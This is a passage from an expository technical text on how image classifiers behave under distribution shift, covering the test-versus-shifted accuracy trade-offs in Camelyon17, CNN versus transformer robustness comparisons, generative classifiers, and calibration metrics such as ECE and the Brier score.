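Teney and colleagues looked for cases in Camelyon17 where accuracy outside the training distribution falls as ordinary test accuracy rises. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks from WILDS, each trained with a different seed, and retrained only the last layer of each, starting from random weights. They used ten new seeds for each network and every training length from 1 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 models.

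They then repeated the retraining with a method that makes models differ on purpose. It trains 24 last layers g₁, …, g₂₄ side by side on the same frozen features h, and minimises

L = L_classification + λ Σₓ Σ_{i<j} ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) shows which features most affect the output of layer i. The second term is large when two layers are sensitive to the same features, so minimising it pushes the layers to rely on different ones. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 and obtained 24,000 more models.

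Among the ordinary retrained layers, new seeds made little difference, but more epochs tended to raise test accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital. These layers covered a narrow range of test accuracies, and for some of the ten networks the trend is visible only in enlarged plots. The deliberately varied layers covered a much wider range and made the trend obvious. In several plots, accuracy at the new hospital rose with test accuracy and then fell, as in the example where the cue becomes weaker.

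Batch normalisation cannot explain the falling part, because all the last layers built on one frozen network receive the same features for a given patch and differ only in how they weight them. The varied layers are weaker evidence about everyday practice, since few developers would train a network that way. But they do show that some last layers work better for the new hospital, and that ordinary training moves away from them.

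The trade-off is also specific to the kind of model Teney and colleagues studied. They note that the best methods on Camelyon17 use extra knowledge about the task and beat all of their models on both the ordinary test set and images from the new hospital.

### Label noise and nuisance features

Wrong training labels can produce a falling line too. A network with enough capacity can memorise a wrong label by giving small weights to features unrelated to the class, which *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls nuisance features. These weights may do little harm on the training distribution, but a shift that changes many nuisance features at once can overwhelm the real signal.

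Suppose a linear classifier gives an image a score of +1, where any positive score is correct, and has a weight of 0.1 on each of k nuisance features. A distribution shift changes each feature independently, by 0.5 on average in the harmful direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The score falls by 0.05k on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1√k. With 10 nuisance features, the classifier misclassifies the shifted image about 6% of the time. With 25 it is wrong 69% of the time, and with 100 almost always.

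Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that grows with k for the same reason. Their theorem assumes that the shift pushes against the learned weights on average. This condition is important because pushes in random directions would mostly cancel, as they do in Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, where the linear trend still holds.

More training data does not always improve accuracy on shifted data, because a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised test accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data.

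They also trained more than 400 convolutional networks on a version of a satellite image dataset in which the region of the world partly predicts the label. With a label-noise rate of 50%, the networks that fitted every training label formed a falling line, whereas those that perfectly fitted clean labels formed a rising one. When early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size kept networks from fitting all the noisy labels, the line still rose, though less clearly.

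A label noise rate of 50% is extreme. On a coloured version of MNIST, where a digit's colour partly predicts its label, the relationship between test accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy stayed positive at low noise rates and turned negative only at higher ones. Label errors at the rate found in ImageNet may therefore be too few to reverse a ranking.

### Why Gaussian noise breaks the line

On CIFAR-10-C, the strength of the relationship depends on the corruption. The relationship is almost perfectly linear for fog, but Miller and colleagues report an R² of only 0.44 for Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel independently.

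Their Gaussian model suggests a reason. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs vary much more in their broad areas of light and dark than in fine detail. Independent noise adds the same amount of variation to both. A classifier that uses a coarse feature with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1 is 93.3% accurate, and so is one that uses a fine feature with mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.1. After noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added, the first is still 91.0% accurate, but the second drops to 61.6%. If the noise instead increased the variance of both features by the same proportion, the two classifiers would remain equally accurate.

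Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same pixel covariance as CIFAR-10 images, and the R² of the linear fit rose to 0.93. But the model doesn't explain why each corruption gives a closer linear fit on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, which they leave as an open question.

### Are reversals rare, or do studies miss them?

Wenzel and colleagues concluded that developers who want robust networks should focus on lowering the ordinary test error. Teney and colleagues reply that such studies miss falling trends because of how the studies choose models. When Teney and colleagues replotted their own Camelyon17 results with only the ordinary layers trained for ten epochs, and put all ten networks in one plot, a vertical line replaced the falling trends.

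Choosing models by test accuracy has a similar effect. Spawrious, a benchmark of spurious correlations, tuned every method for test accuracy and reported no correlation between ordinary and shifted performance. All the methods scored 98% to 99% on the ordinary test, so there was hardly any range in which a correlation could appear.

This criticism is fair for studies that keep only the most accurate version of each network, but it does not explain the rising lines. Miller and colleagues' experiments included half-trained and badly tuned networks, the kinds of model that Teney and colleagues say are missing elsewhere. These networks also stayed on the line when tested on re-collected CIFAR-10 images, images with artificial fog, and later satellite photographs.

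Teney and colleagues' wider search gives mixed results. They report falling patterns on four of five further datasets, but only two of the five contain images. One is Waterbirds, a synthetic collection whose makers reversed the link between bird and background in the test data, so a falling pattern is unsurprising. The other consists of yearbook portraits from different periods. Accuracy on the earlier and later portraits mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

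Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often reversals occur. For images, the evidence suggests that they are uncommon among networks of very different quality, unless a shift turns a useful cue into a misleading one. They are more of a concern when the candidates are all among the most accurate, as they usually are when developers have to choose.

### Other measurements on ordinary data

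Without shifted images, replacing test accuracy with another measurement on the training distribution may not rank networks any better. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on such measurements for regression. Suppose two possible explanations of the data differ by a typical amount ε on the training distribution, and a test uses n measurements with noise of standard deviation σ. Whichever test we choose, its chance of picking the right explanation is at most Φ(√n · ε/2σ) for at least one of the two. If ε is a thousandth of σ and n is 10,000, this is 52%, barely better than chance. To do better, we have to assume something about which features will remain reliable.

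In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) assume that networks with richer internal features generalise better. In a network's second-to-last layer, the images of one class form a cloud of points. The participation ratio is a simple measure of how many directions the cloud occupies. It equals (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance in direction i. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.7. Chou and colleagues mainly use two more elaborate measures, effective dimension and utility, which give more weight to the points that matter for separating classes. Low values suggest that the network has compressed each class so much that it has lost detail.

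In one study, convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 were frozen and given a new last layer, fitted to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Geometric measures predicted accuracy on the new classes much better than CIFAR-10 test accuracy did, so they are useful for choosing a network to retrain on new classes. When the original networks were tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images instead, test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a dependable one.

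Even the result for new classes is weaker than it looks. PyTorch, a software library, offers an older and a newer set of trained weights for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set always has higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues report that choosing by their measures gave the better set for a new task 73% of the time, against 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy. The 73% is 92 correct choices out of 126, from 14 architectures and nine tasks. For 13 of those architectures, the measures ranked the older weights higher. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases, or 67%, and the measures' whole advantage over that rule comes from the one remaining architecture.

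Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, start from a different assumption, that a good network gives similar outputs for images with the same meaning. Their score is

STAMP = 1 − SV/AV

where SV is the average squared distance between a network's outputs for two related images, and AV is the same average for two unrelated images. For chest X-rays, related images are successive scans of one patient. A ResNet-18 had an SV of 0.0050 and an AV of 0.0224, so its score was 0.78. The division matters because a network that gave every patient nearly the same output would have a low SV without being any use.

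Mahbub and Biswas scored 44 chest X-ray models on images from the collection used for training, and compared the scores with the models' AUC on four other collections. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and AUC on those four collections, alongside the same correlations for AUC on the ordinary test set.

| Shifted X-rays | STAMP | Ordinary test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.855 | 0.861 |
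| CheXpert | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.844 | 0.887 |
| RSNA | 0.311 | 0.291 |
| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 |

Both correlations are low on RSNA, which is labelled only for pneumonia, while both scores cover 14 diseases. A STAMP score calculated from the pneumonia output alone had a correlation of 0.663 there. STAMP ranks the models about as well as the ordinary test does, and on X-rays it needs only repeated scans, not diagnoses. It may also add information, since its rank correlation with performance on VinDr-CXR was still 0.545 after allowing for the ordinary AUC. How much it adds is unclear, because the paper gives two correlations, 0.41 and 0.70, between STAMP and how far models lie from the usual line on VinDr-CXR.

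The results on photographs are stronger. This version of STAMP uses pairs of images from the same class as its related images, so it does need class labels. For 27 ImageNet networks, its rank correlation ranged from 0.905 on ImageNet-C to 0.984 on ObjectNet. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from different regions and income levels, its rank correlation was 0.940, compared with 0.902 for ImageNet accuracy.

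Mahbub and Biswas did not test STAMP on Camelyon17, where a better guide than test accuracy would be most useful. They cite a rank correlation of 0.820 on that dataset for Inside-Out (Peng and colleagues, 2026), which is based on how a network's layers depend on each other. Inside-Out works only on vision transformers, so it cannot rank the convolutional networks whose results at the new hospital vary widely.

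## Differences between architectures on shifted data

When several rules fit the training images equally well, the architecture helps determine which one a network learns. Researchers call this built-in preference an inductive bias. For example, the shared filters of a convolutional network would have prevented the network in Geirhos and colleagues' star-and-moon experiment from relying on position. Since about 2021, much of the debate has been about whether attention, the central operation of a transformer, makes networks more accurate on shifted data than convolution does.

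### How an architecture can favour one feature over another

Moving an image can change a convolutional network's features even though the network uses the same filters at every position, because the layers that shrink the grid discard positions. For example, a layer that keeps the larger value in each pair of pixels turns the row 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 into 3, 3, 0. If the bright bar moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0 and the result is 0, 3, 0, so later layers receive a bar half as wide. ResNet-50 shrinks a picture 224 pixels wide to a grid 7 cells wide. Ignoring the edges, only movements by multiples of 32 pixels are certain to leave its final features the same apart from their position. We can't tell from this arithmetic how often a smaller movement changes the label.

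Small filters may encourage a network to rely on texture. After one layer of 3 × 3 filters, each value in the output grid depends on a 3 × 3 region of the picture, called its receptive field. Each further layer widens that region by two pixels, so reaching 11 × 11 takes five layers. Shrinking the grid makes the region grow faster, and a deep network can in principle learn whole shapes. But small patterns are available from the first layers, and ResNet-50 averages its last grid over all positions before classifying the picture. A few patches of elephant skin can therefore strongly affect the prediction even when the outline is a cat's.

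A vision transformer has no such limit on distance. It turns each patch i of the picture into a list of numbers, from which learned weights compute a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The new list for patch i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

and d is the length of the queries and keys. Any patch can draw on any other from the first layer, and how much it does so depends on what both contain. In a convolution, the weights depend only on relative position.

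In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) tested whether attention produces features that survive a shift, as many researchers had expected. They joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 pictures so that, for example, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, and trained 13 networks to tell the two combinations apart. Accuracy stayed above 95% when they randomised the CIFAR-10 pictures, but fell to between 48% and 53%, roughly chance, when they randomised the digits. Both the transformers and the convolutional networks had learned the digits and ignored the vehicles. The networks did not need to learn the vehicles, because the digits alone solve the task, but attention did not lead the transformers to learn them either.

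One texture experiment used pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another. The largest standard vision transformer, ViT-L/16, chose the shape's class in 47% of them, more than any other network. Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, had the lowest score, 27%. The convolutional networks scored between 31% and 37%. Attention alone therefore doesn't determine how much a network relies on texture.

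### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

Early comparisons often set ResNet-50 against a transformer more than three times its size, with different training data and augmentation. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) instead compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with about 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and the two reached almost the same test accuracy.

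The architectures were compared on three kinds of shifted data. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs selected because ResNets do badly on them. ImageNet-C contains images with the usual artificial corruptions and is scored by mean corruption error, where lower is better. Stylized-ImageNet removes the original textures and keeps the overall shapes.

| Network and training recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet |
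|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, recipe of DeiT-S | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

With the standard training recipes, DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, 9.9 on ImageNet-C and 4.7 on Stylized-ImageNet. But DeiT-S was trained with the AdamW optimiser and three kinds of augmentation, none of which were used for ResNet-50. RandAug distorts pictures at random, MixUp blends two together, and CutMix pastes a piece of one into another.

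Giving ResNet-50 the whole DeiT-S recipe helped only a little, partly because the recipe's optimiser, AdamW, suits ResNet-50 badly. Switching to AdamW alone lowered its test accuracy by a point. Bai and colleagues then varied one part of the recipe at a time. The best version kept ResNet-50's usual optimiser, lowered the learning rate smoothly, and added RandAug and MixUp.

"Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?" attributes the gap between ResNet-50 and the transformer on shifted data mainly to the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures" rather than to the training recipe. Its figures suggest a larger role for the recipe. The best recipe for ResNet-50 closes 57% of the gap on ImageNet-C, 53% on Stylized-ImageNet and 34% on ImageNet-A, but lowers test accuracy by 1.2 points. That recipe was chosen by its scores on these same shifted sets, which somewhat favours ResNet-50, though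 only a handful of recipes were tried. The largest remaining gap, 5.9 points, is on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen in a way that puts ResNets at a disadvantage.

A larger ResNet and longer training narrowed DeiT-S's lead on two of the three shifted sets. After 300 epochs, DeiT-S had a test accuracy of 79.9%, and ResNet-101, a convolutional network twice its size, had 80.2%. On ImageNet-A, DeiT-S's lead fell from 5.9 points over the best ResNet-50 to 1.6 over ResNet-101. Its lead also fell on ImageNet-C, from 4.3 points to 3.0, but grew on Stylized-ImageNet, from 2.2 to 3.2.

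In one related test, augmentation accounted for the entire gap. Bai and colleagues covered up to a tenth of each picture with patches of texture chosen to make the network misclassify it. DeiT-S remained 47.7% accurate and ResNet-50 19.7%. After training with CutMix, which also pastes patches from other pictures into each picture, ResNet-50 reached 49.1%.

A distillation experiment, in which one network learned to imitate the output probabilities of another, also supports a real effect of architecture. A ResNet-50 that imitated DeiT-S scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S that imitated ResNet-50 scored 10.9%, more than twice its teacher's score. Learning to imitate another network on the training images evidently does not fully determine how a network behaves on other images, and the two architectures behave differently there.

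The second experiment fed the output of a small ResNet into a small transformer. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than DeiT-S. The gains over ResNet-50 may not be due to attention, because adding transformer blocks also changes the normalisation, the activation functions and the arrangement of layers.

### Convolutional networks with parts from transformers

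In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested some of these factors separately. Two of them had worked on the earlier paper, but this time they reached the opposite conclusion. They copied parts of the transformer other than attention into ResNets, trained every network with the same 300-epoch recipe, and kept the computation per image close to DeiT-S's.

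The experiments began with four modified ResNets that use depthwise convolution, in which each filter works on a single channel, so larger filters add little computation. The table shows the model that ended with the best scores, as changes were added one at a time.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
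| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Modified ResNet | 79.7% | 12.9% | 47.9 | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| + 16-pixel patches | 77.9% | 17.0% | 43.9 | 44.6% | 32.0% |
| + fewer normalisation and activation layers | 79.1% | 18.6% | 41.5 | 48.0% | 33.8% |
| + 11 × 11 filters | 79.2% | 20.2% | 40.9 | 48.7% | 35.2% |

The first change is to how the network shrinks the picture. A ResNet starts with overlapping filters and a pooling layer, which together reduce the width to a quarter. Wang and colleagues instead cut the picture into separate 16 × 16 patches, as a transformer does. The final grid is 7 × 7 in both designs. In all four modified ResNets, the patches lowered test accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points but improved every score on shifted data. A developer who judged the change by the ordinary test set would have rejected it each time. Better tolerance to small movements probably does not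 explain the improvement, since moving a picture by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch.

Larger filters widen the receptive field within a single layer. They generally helped when Wang and colleagues added them alone, though the gains tapered off at the largest sizes. They helped less reliably when combined with patches. In one of the four networks, adding 11 × 11 filters to the patches lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 43.8% to 42.9% and on ImageNet-Sketch from 30.6% to 29.6%.

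An ordinary ResNet block has three batch normalisation layers and three activation functions (simple steps that, for example, replace negative numbers with zero). Wang and colleagues kept one of each. The results depend heavily on which ones are kept. With only the first activation, the modified ResNet in the table fell to 67.8% accuracy on ordinary images. With the right activation, cutting its normalisation layers from three to one raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 44.2% to 47.2% and lowered the ImageNet-C error from 47.3 to 45.0. In two of the other networks, the same cut changed no score by more than 1.2 points, so the benefit of less normalisation depends on the rest of the design.

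With all the changes combined, each of the four networks beat DeiT-S on all four shifted sets. Some of these wins are narrow. Over three seeds, one network had an average ImageNet-C error of 41.7 with a standard deviation of 0.6, against 42.8 for a single DeiT-S result. If DeiT-S varies as much, that difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. The 6.8-point lead on ImageNet-R in the table is far too large to be seed noise, since the standard deviation there was 0.1. Wang and colleagues also appear to have chosen the filter sizes and layer placement using the same shifted sets that they report, a problem that repeating the runs doesn't correct.

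On ImageNet-A, which was not among the four sets, DeiT-S kept its lead, scoring 19.9% against 11.8% to 14.0% for the new networks. Enlarging the test images from 224 to 320 pixels narrowed the gap, with DeiT-S at 23.6% and the new networks at 19.0% to 22.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the objects in ImageNet-A are often small. If so, part of the gap reflects image resolution more than any general robustness of transformers.

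Their results also include a transformer, Swin-T, that does poorly on corrupted images. Its ImageNet-C error is 48.4, against 42.8 for DeiT-S, even though its test accuracy is higher (81.4% against 79.8%). So a convolutional network does not need attention to do well on shifted data, and attention does not guarantee that a transformer will.

### ConvNeXt and the effect of everything else

ConvNeXt, a convolutional architecture from 2022, already combines several of these changes: 7 × 7 depthwise filters, fewer activation functions, and layer normalisation in place of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation calculates its averages from each image it processes, so it does not rely on averages stored during training, which may be wrong for a new hospital's stain.

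Pinto and colleagues compared published ConvNeXt networks with transformers and with BiT, an enlarged ResNet. All were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of the usual ImageNet, but each kept its own training recipe. ConvNeXt and the transformer Swin come in closely matched sizes. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B have 88 and 87 million weights, and ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L have 196 and 195 million. Each pair was compared on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, and ConvNeXt was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.6 percentage points. The exception was the larger pair on ImageNet-A, where Swin-L reached 59.5% and ConvNeXt-L 58.2%.

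Pinto and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner when accuracy, confidence and the detection of unknown classes are all considered. In their results, ConvNeXt tended to be more accurate on shifted images. But it was also 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate on ordinary images, so we would expect it to have some advantage on shifted ones, and each result comes from only one trained network.

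The comparisons differ in what they hold equal:

| | ResNet-50 and DeiT-S (2021) | Modified ResNets and DeiT-S (2022) | ConvNeXt and Swin (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 25 and 22 million weights | Similar computation per image | Nearly equal within each pair |
| Augmentation | Varied for ResNet-50 | Identical | Each network's own |
| Pretraining data | None | None | ImageNet-21k for all |
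| Training length | 100 epochs, then 300 | 300 epochs | Each network's own |
| Seeds | One run reported | Three for the modified ResNets | One published network each |

Several of these factors can matter more than the architecture. Without ImageNet-21k pretraining, ConvNeXt-B loses 1.8 points on ordinary images and 16.8 on ImageNet-A. It leads Swin-B, also without that pretraining, by only 1.4 points on ImageNet-A. Comparisons between a pretrained transformer and a convolutional network trained from scratch may therefore mostly measure the effect of pretraining. Pinto and colleagues found such comparisons in earlier work.

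Even changing how test images are prepared can reverse a ranking. When Pinto and colleagues scaled and cropped all images in the same way, the smallest BiT network scored 11.0% on ImageNet-A and ViT-B/16 scored 24.2%. When they instead prepared the images with the settings recommended for each network in a widely used software library, the same BiT network scored 26.9% and the same ViT-B/16 scored 23.3%.

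In Wang and colleagues' repeated runs, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.6 points on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet. If Bai and colleagues' networks vary as much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of at most about 0.85 points. In that case, the gaps of 4.3 and 2.2 points that remained after Bai and colleagues improved ResNet-50's training recipe are probably too large to come from seed differences alone.

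"Model size" is ambiguous. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have slightly over 300 million weights, but ViT-L/16 needs about four times as much computation per image because it uses smaller patches. BiT's largest network, with 936 million weights, is usually less accurate than ConvNeXt-B, which has 88 million.

Pinto and colleagues object to matched recipes altogether, because a shared recipe may handicap one architecture. ResNet-50, for example, loses accuracy under AdamW. A researcher who wants to know what attention contributes has to hold the recipe fixed, or search equally hard for a good recipe for each network. A hospital choosing between two available networks can test both on its own scans, because it doesn't need to know where the difference comes from.

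### Road scenes and other kinds of test

*Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) compares architectures in a setting closer to practical use. It uses about 25,000 training images cropped from an American driving dataset, each showing one main object from one of seven classes, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. On the 4,867 ordinary test images, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 94.8%, EfficientNet-B0 94.7% and ResNet-50 93.6%. The standard error is about 0.3 points and the top two differ by about five images, so the ordinary test gives no reason to prefer either.

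The shifted images came from German roads, Canadian winter drives, and the ordinary test set with artificial rain and fog added. Another set contained unusual objects, such as concrete mixers and seated people. ConvNeXt-Tiny dropped to 91.2% in light fog, 83.0% in heavy fog and 72.9% in heavy rain. It scored 96.5% on the German images, but these include only cars and pedestrians, which makes the task easier.

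Diet and colleagues report that ConvNeXt-Tiny was the most robust of the three networks and ResNet-50 the least, although ResNet-50 has about five times as many weights as EfficientNet-B0. The evidence for this ranking is uneven. They give exact accuracies on shifted images only for ConvNeXt-Tiny, and compare the three networks in charts that pool each baseline network with several uncertainty-aware versions. For classification, they argue mainly from ConvNeXt-Tiny's better calibration. They repeated training five times for the separate task of locating objects, but report no repeats for classification. The result agrees with the ImageNet comparisons but does not make them much more precise.

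A network that does well under corruption can still fail on another kind of test. Spratling tested leading networks from the November 2024 version of RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist corruption or adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to cause errors). The score is the share of images a network handles correctly, either by accepting them with the right label or by rejecting those it would have misclassified. The network must also reject images of unknown classes and unrecognisable images, such as random noise. Spratling used the same confidence threshold for all images, set so that the network accepts 95% of the ordinary images it classifies correctly.

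Among networks trained to resist corruption, the transformer DeiT-B and the convolutional ResNet-50 scored almost the same on corrupted ImageNet images, at 74.7% and 74.8%, but 99.6% and 58.9% on unrecognisable images. Such a large gap does not hold between transformers and convolutional networks in general. The transformer Swin-L and a version of the convolutional ConvNeXt-L, which are almost equal in size and were both trained against adversarial changes, score within 3.3 points of each other on every kind of image.

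Training made a larger difference than architecture in those pairs. Spratling also trained one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 in five ways. Adversarial training raised its score on adversarial images from 3.6% to 68.6% but lowered its score on unrecognisable images from 62.6% to 13.3%. An augmentation method that mixes training pictures with complex patterns reached 99.7% on unrecognisable images but only 5.6% on adversarial ones. None of these scores alone could measure a general ability to cope with shifted data.

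Experiments from 2026 make small differences between architectures even harder to trust. After Volkov and colleagues corrected ImageNet labels, EfficientNetV2 no longer led the transformer SigLIP 2. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, print size and camera zoom changed accuracy by far more than the difference between ConvNeXt and Swin.

### Changing the training objective

All the networks discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns p(x | y), how likely an image is given its class, and then uses Bayes' rule to choose the class with the highest p(x | y)p(y). Li, Kumar and Pathak reported in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (December 2025) that generative classifiers did better on five shifted datasets.

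Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, can also be used to classify them. The classifier adds random noise to a picture and predicts that noise once for each possible class. It repeats this with many samples of noise and chooses the class with the smallest average error. The reasoning is that a discriminative network can rely on a shortcut, such as the water behind a bird, whereas a generative one has to account for the whole picture and so must learn the bird as well.

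The table gives accuracy on shifted data or, for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, on the worst-performing group. For FMoW, it gives accuracy on the worst-performing region in later years. The discriminative column shows the best result from four training methods, three of which aim to reduce reliance on misleading cues.

| Dataset | Ordinary data, standard training | Ordinary data, generative | Shifted data, best discriminative | Shifted data, generative |
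|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The advantage of generative classifiers over discriminative ones on shifted data varies greatly, and on CelebA it is half a point. On Waterbirds and FMoW the generative classifiers are also better on ordinary data, and both kinds lie on the same line relating accuracy on ordinary data to accuracy on shifted data. The generative classifiers show effective robustness, meaning they lie above the discriminative line, on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17. The Camelyon17 result is uncertain because the plotted generative results for images are checkpoints from a single training run, and networks with similar test accuracy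 can differ widely in accuracy at the new hospital.

The models in the image experiments also differ in more than their training objective. The diffusion model has a different architecture and 395 million weights, while the smallest discriminative network, ResNet-50, has 26 million. Li and colleagues found no improvement from size among discriminative networks up to ResNet-152, but even ResNet-152 is much smaller than the diffusion model.

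The text experiment isolates the effect of the training objective. With the same transformer and the same number of weights, changing the objective from discriminative, p(y | x), to generative, p(x | y), raised accuracy on the worst group of online comments from 35.7% to 61.4%. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%, so selecting a model by ordinary test accuracy would have meant choosing the worse one for that group. Training the discriminative model to predict the text as an extra task made no difference. This is good evidence that the objective can matter by itself, though the controlled comparison is on text, not images.

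A linear example shows when the generative approach should help. Suppose a reliable feature equals the label, +1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation σ, and a misleading cue, also +1 or −1, matches the label 90% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, weights each independent feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. The weight is 2/σ² for the reliable feature and 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, for the cue.

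If σ is 0.15, the reliable feature has a weight of about 89, and a wrong cue almost never changes the answer. If σ is 0.6, the weight falls to 5.6, and even with unlimited training data the classifier would be right on only about 63% of the examples whose cue is wrong. Li and colleagues ran simulations with many added noisy features and limited training data. At σ = 0.15, the generative classifier did better than a discriminative one on examples with a wrong cue, but at σ = 0.6 it did worse on both ordinary and shifted data. Generative training favours the feature that is most consistent within a class, which helps only if that feature still predicts the class after the shift.

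The amount of computation required is the main obstacle to using these classifiers. A satellite image in FMoW has 62 possible classes, so with 100 samples of noise per class, one prediction would take 6,200 passes through the diffusion model, compared with one pass through ResNet-50.

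## How a network's confidence is scored

The comparisons between architectures mostly measured accuracy on shifted data, but researchers also use "robust" for two other abilities. One is lowering confidence to match any loss of accuracy on shifted data, so that users know to trust the network less. The other is giving low confidence to images from classes the network was not trained on, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network. Each of the three invented networks below has only one of these three abilities.

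| Network | Accuracy, clear and foggy images | Mean confidence, clear and foggy images | Mean confidence, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 90% | 95%, 98% | 97% |
| B | 95%, 60% | 95%, 60% | 92% |
| C | 95%, 60% | 95%, 90% | 30% |

Networks A, B and C have the same test accuracy. Network A stays fairly accurate on foggy images, but its confidence rises as its accuracy falls. Network B's confidence falls as much as its accuracy on foggy images, but it confidently labels house numbers as trucks or frogs. Network C has low confidence on house numbers, but on foggy images it is 90% confident and right only 60% of the time.

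In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) distinguish preventing errors, which accuracy measures, from detecting the errors that still occur. They found four research fields working on detection, each with its own measures, so researchers had rarely compared methods with the same purpose on the same test.

### Calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort a network's n predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

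ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin Bₘ.

Suppose two networks classify the same ten images into two classes, and each gets six right. The first network's confidence is 0.9 on every image, and the second's is 0.6. Each network's predictions all fall into one bin, so the calibration error is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3 for the first network and |0.6 − 0.6| = 0 for the second.

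This measure doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, so Seligmann and colleagues also report a signed version, which leaves out the absolute value. It equals the network's accuracy minus its mean confidence, however the predictions are binned. For the first network it is −0.3, and the minus sign means overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a network that is 20 points overconfident on half of the images and 20 points underconfident on the rest scores zero. Seligmann and colleagues found that such cancellation rarely matters, because most of their models erred in the same direction on nearly all predictions.

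The unsigned calibration error depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a network is 72% confident on 100 images and gets 82 of them right, and is 78% confident on another 100 and gets 68 right. If one bin covers confidences from 0.7 to 0.8, its accuracy and average confidence are both 75%, and the error is 0. Splitting that bin at 0.75 raises the error to 0.1.

Small test sets also inflate the expected calibration error. Chance moves each bin's accuracy up or down, and these deviations don't cancel because the measure uses their absolute values. With 500 images in ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated network that is about 75% accurate in every bin would score about 0.05, compared with about 0.01 for 10,000 images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, consider binning a major limitation of the measure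 for these reasons and report the Brier score alongside it.

### Proper scoring rules

The negative log-likelihood, or log loss, uses only the probability that the network gave to the true label:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The Brier score compares the whole list of probabilities with the right answer. For one image and k classes, it is

(1/k) Σ_c (p_c − t_c)²

where t_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Researchers then average this over the images. Lower is better for both scores.

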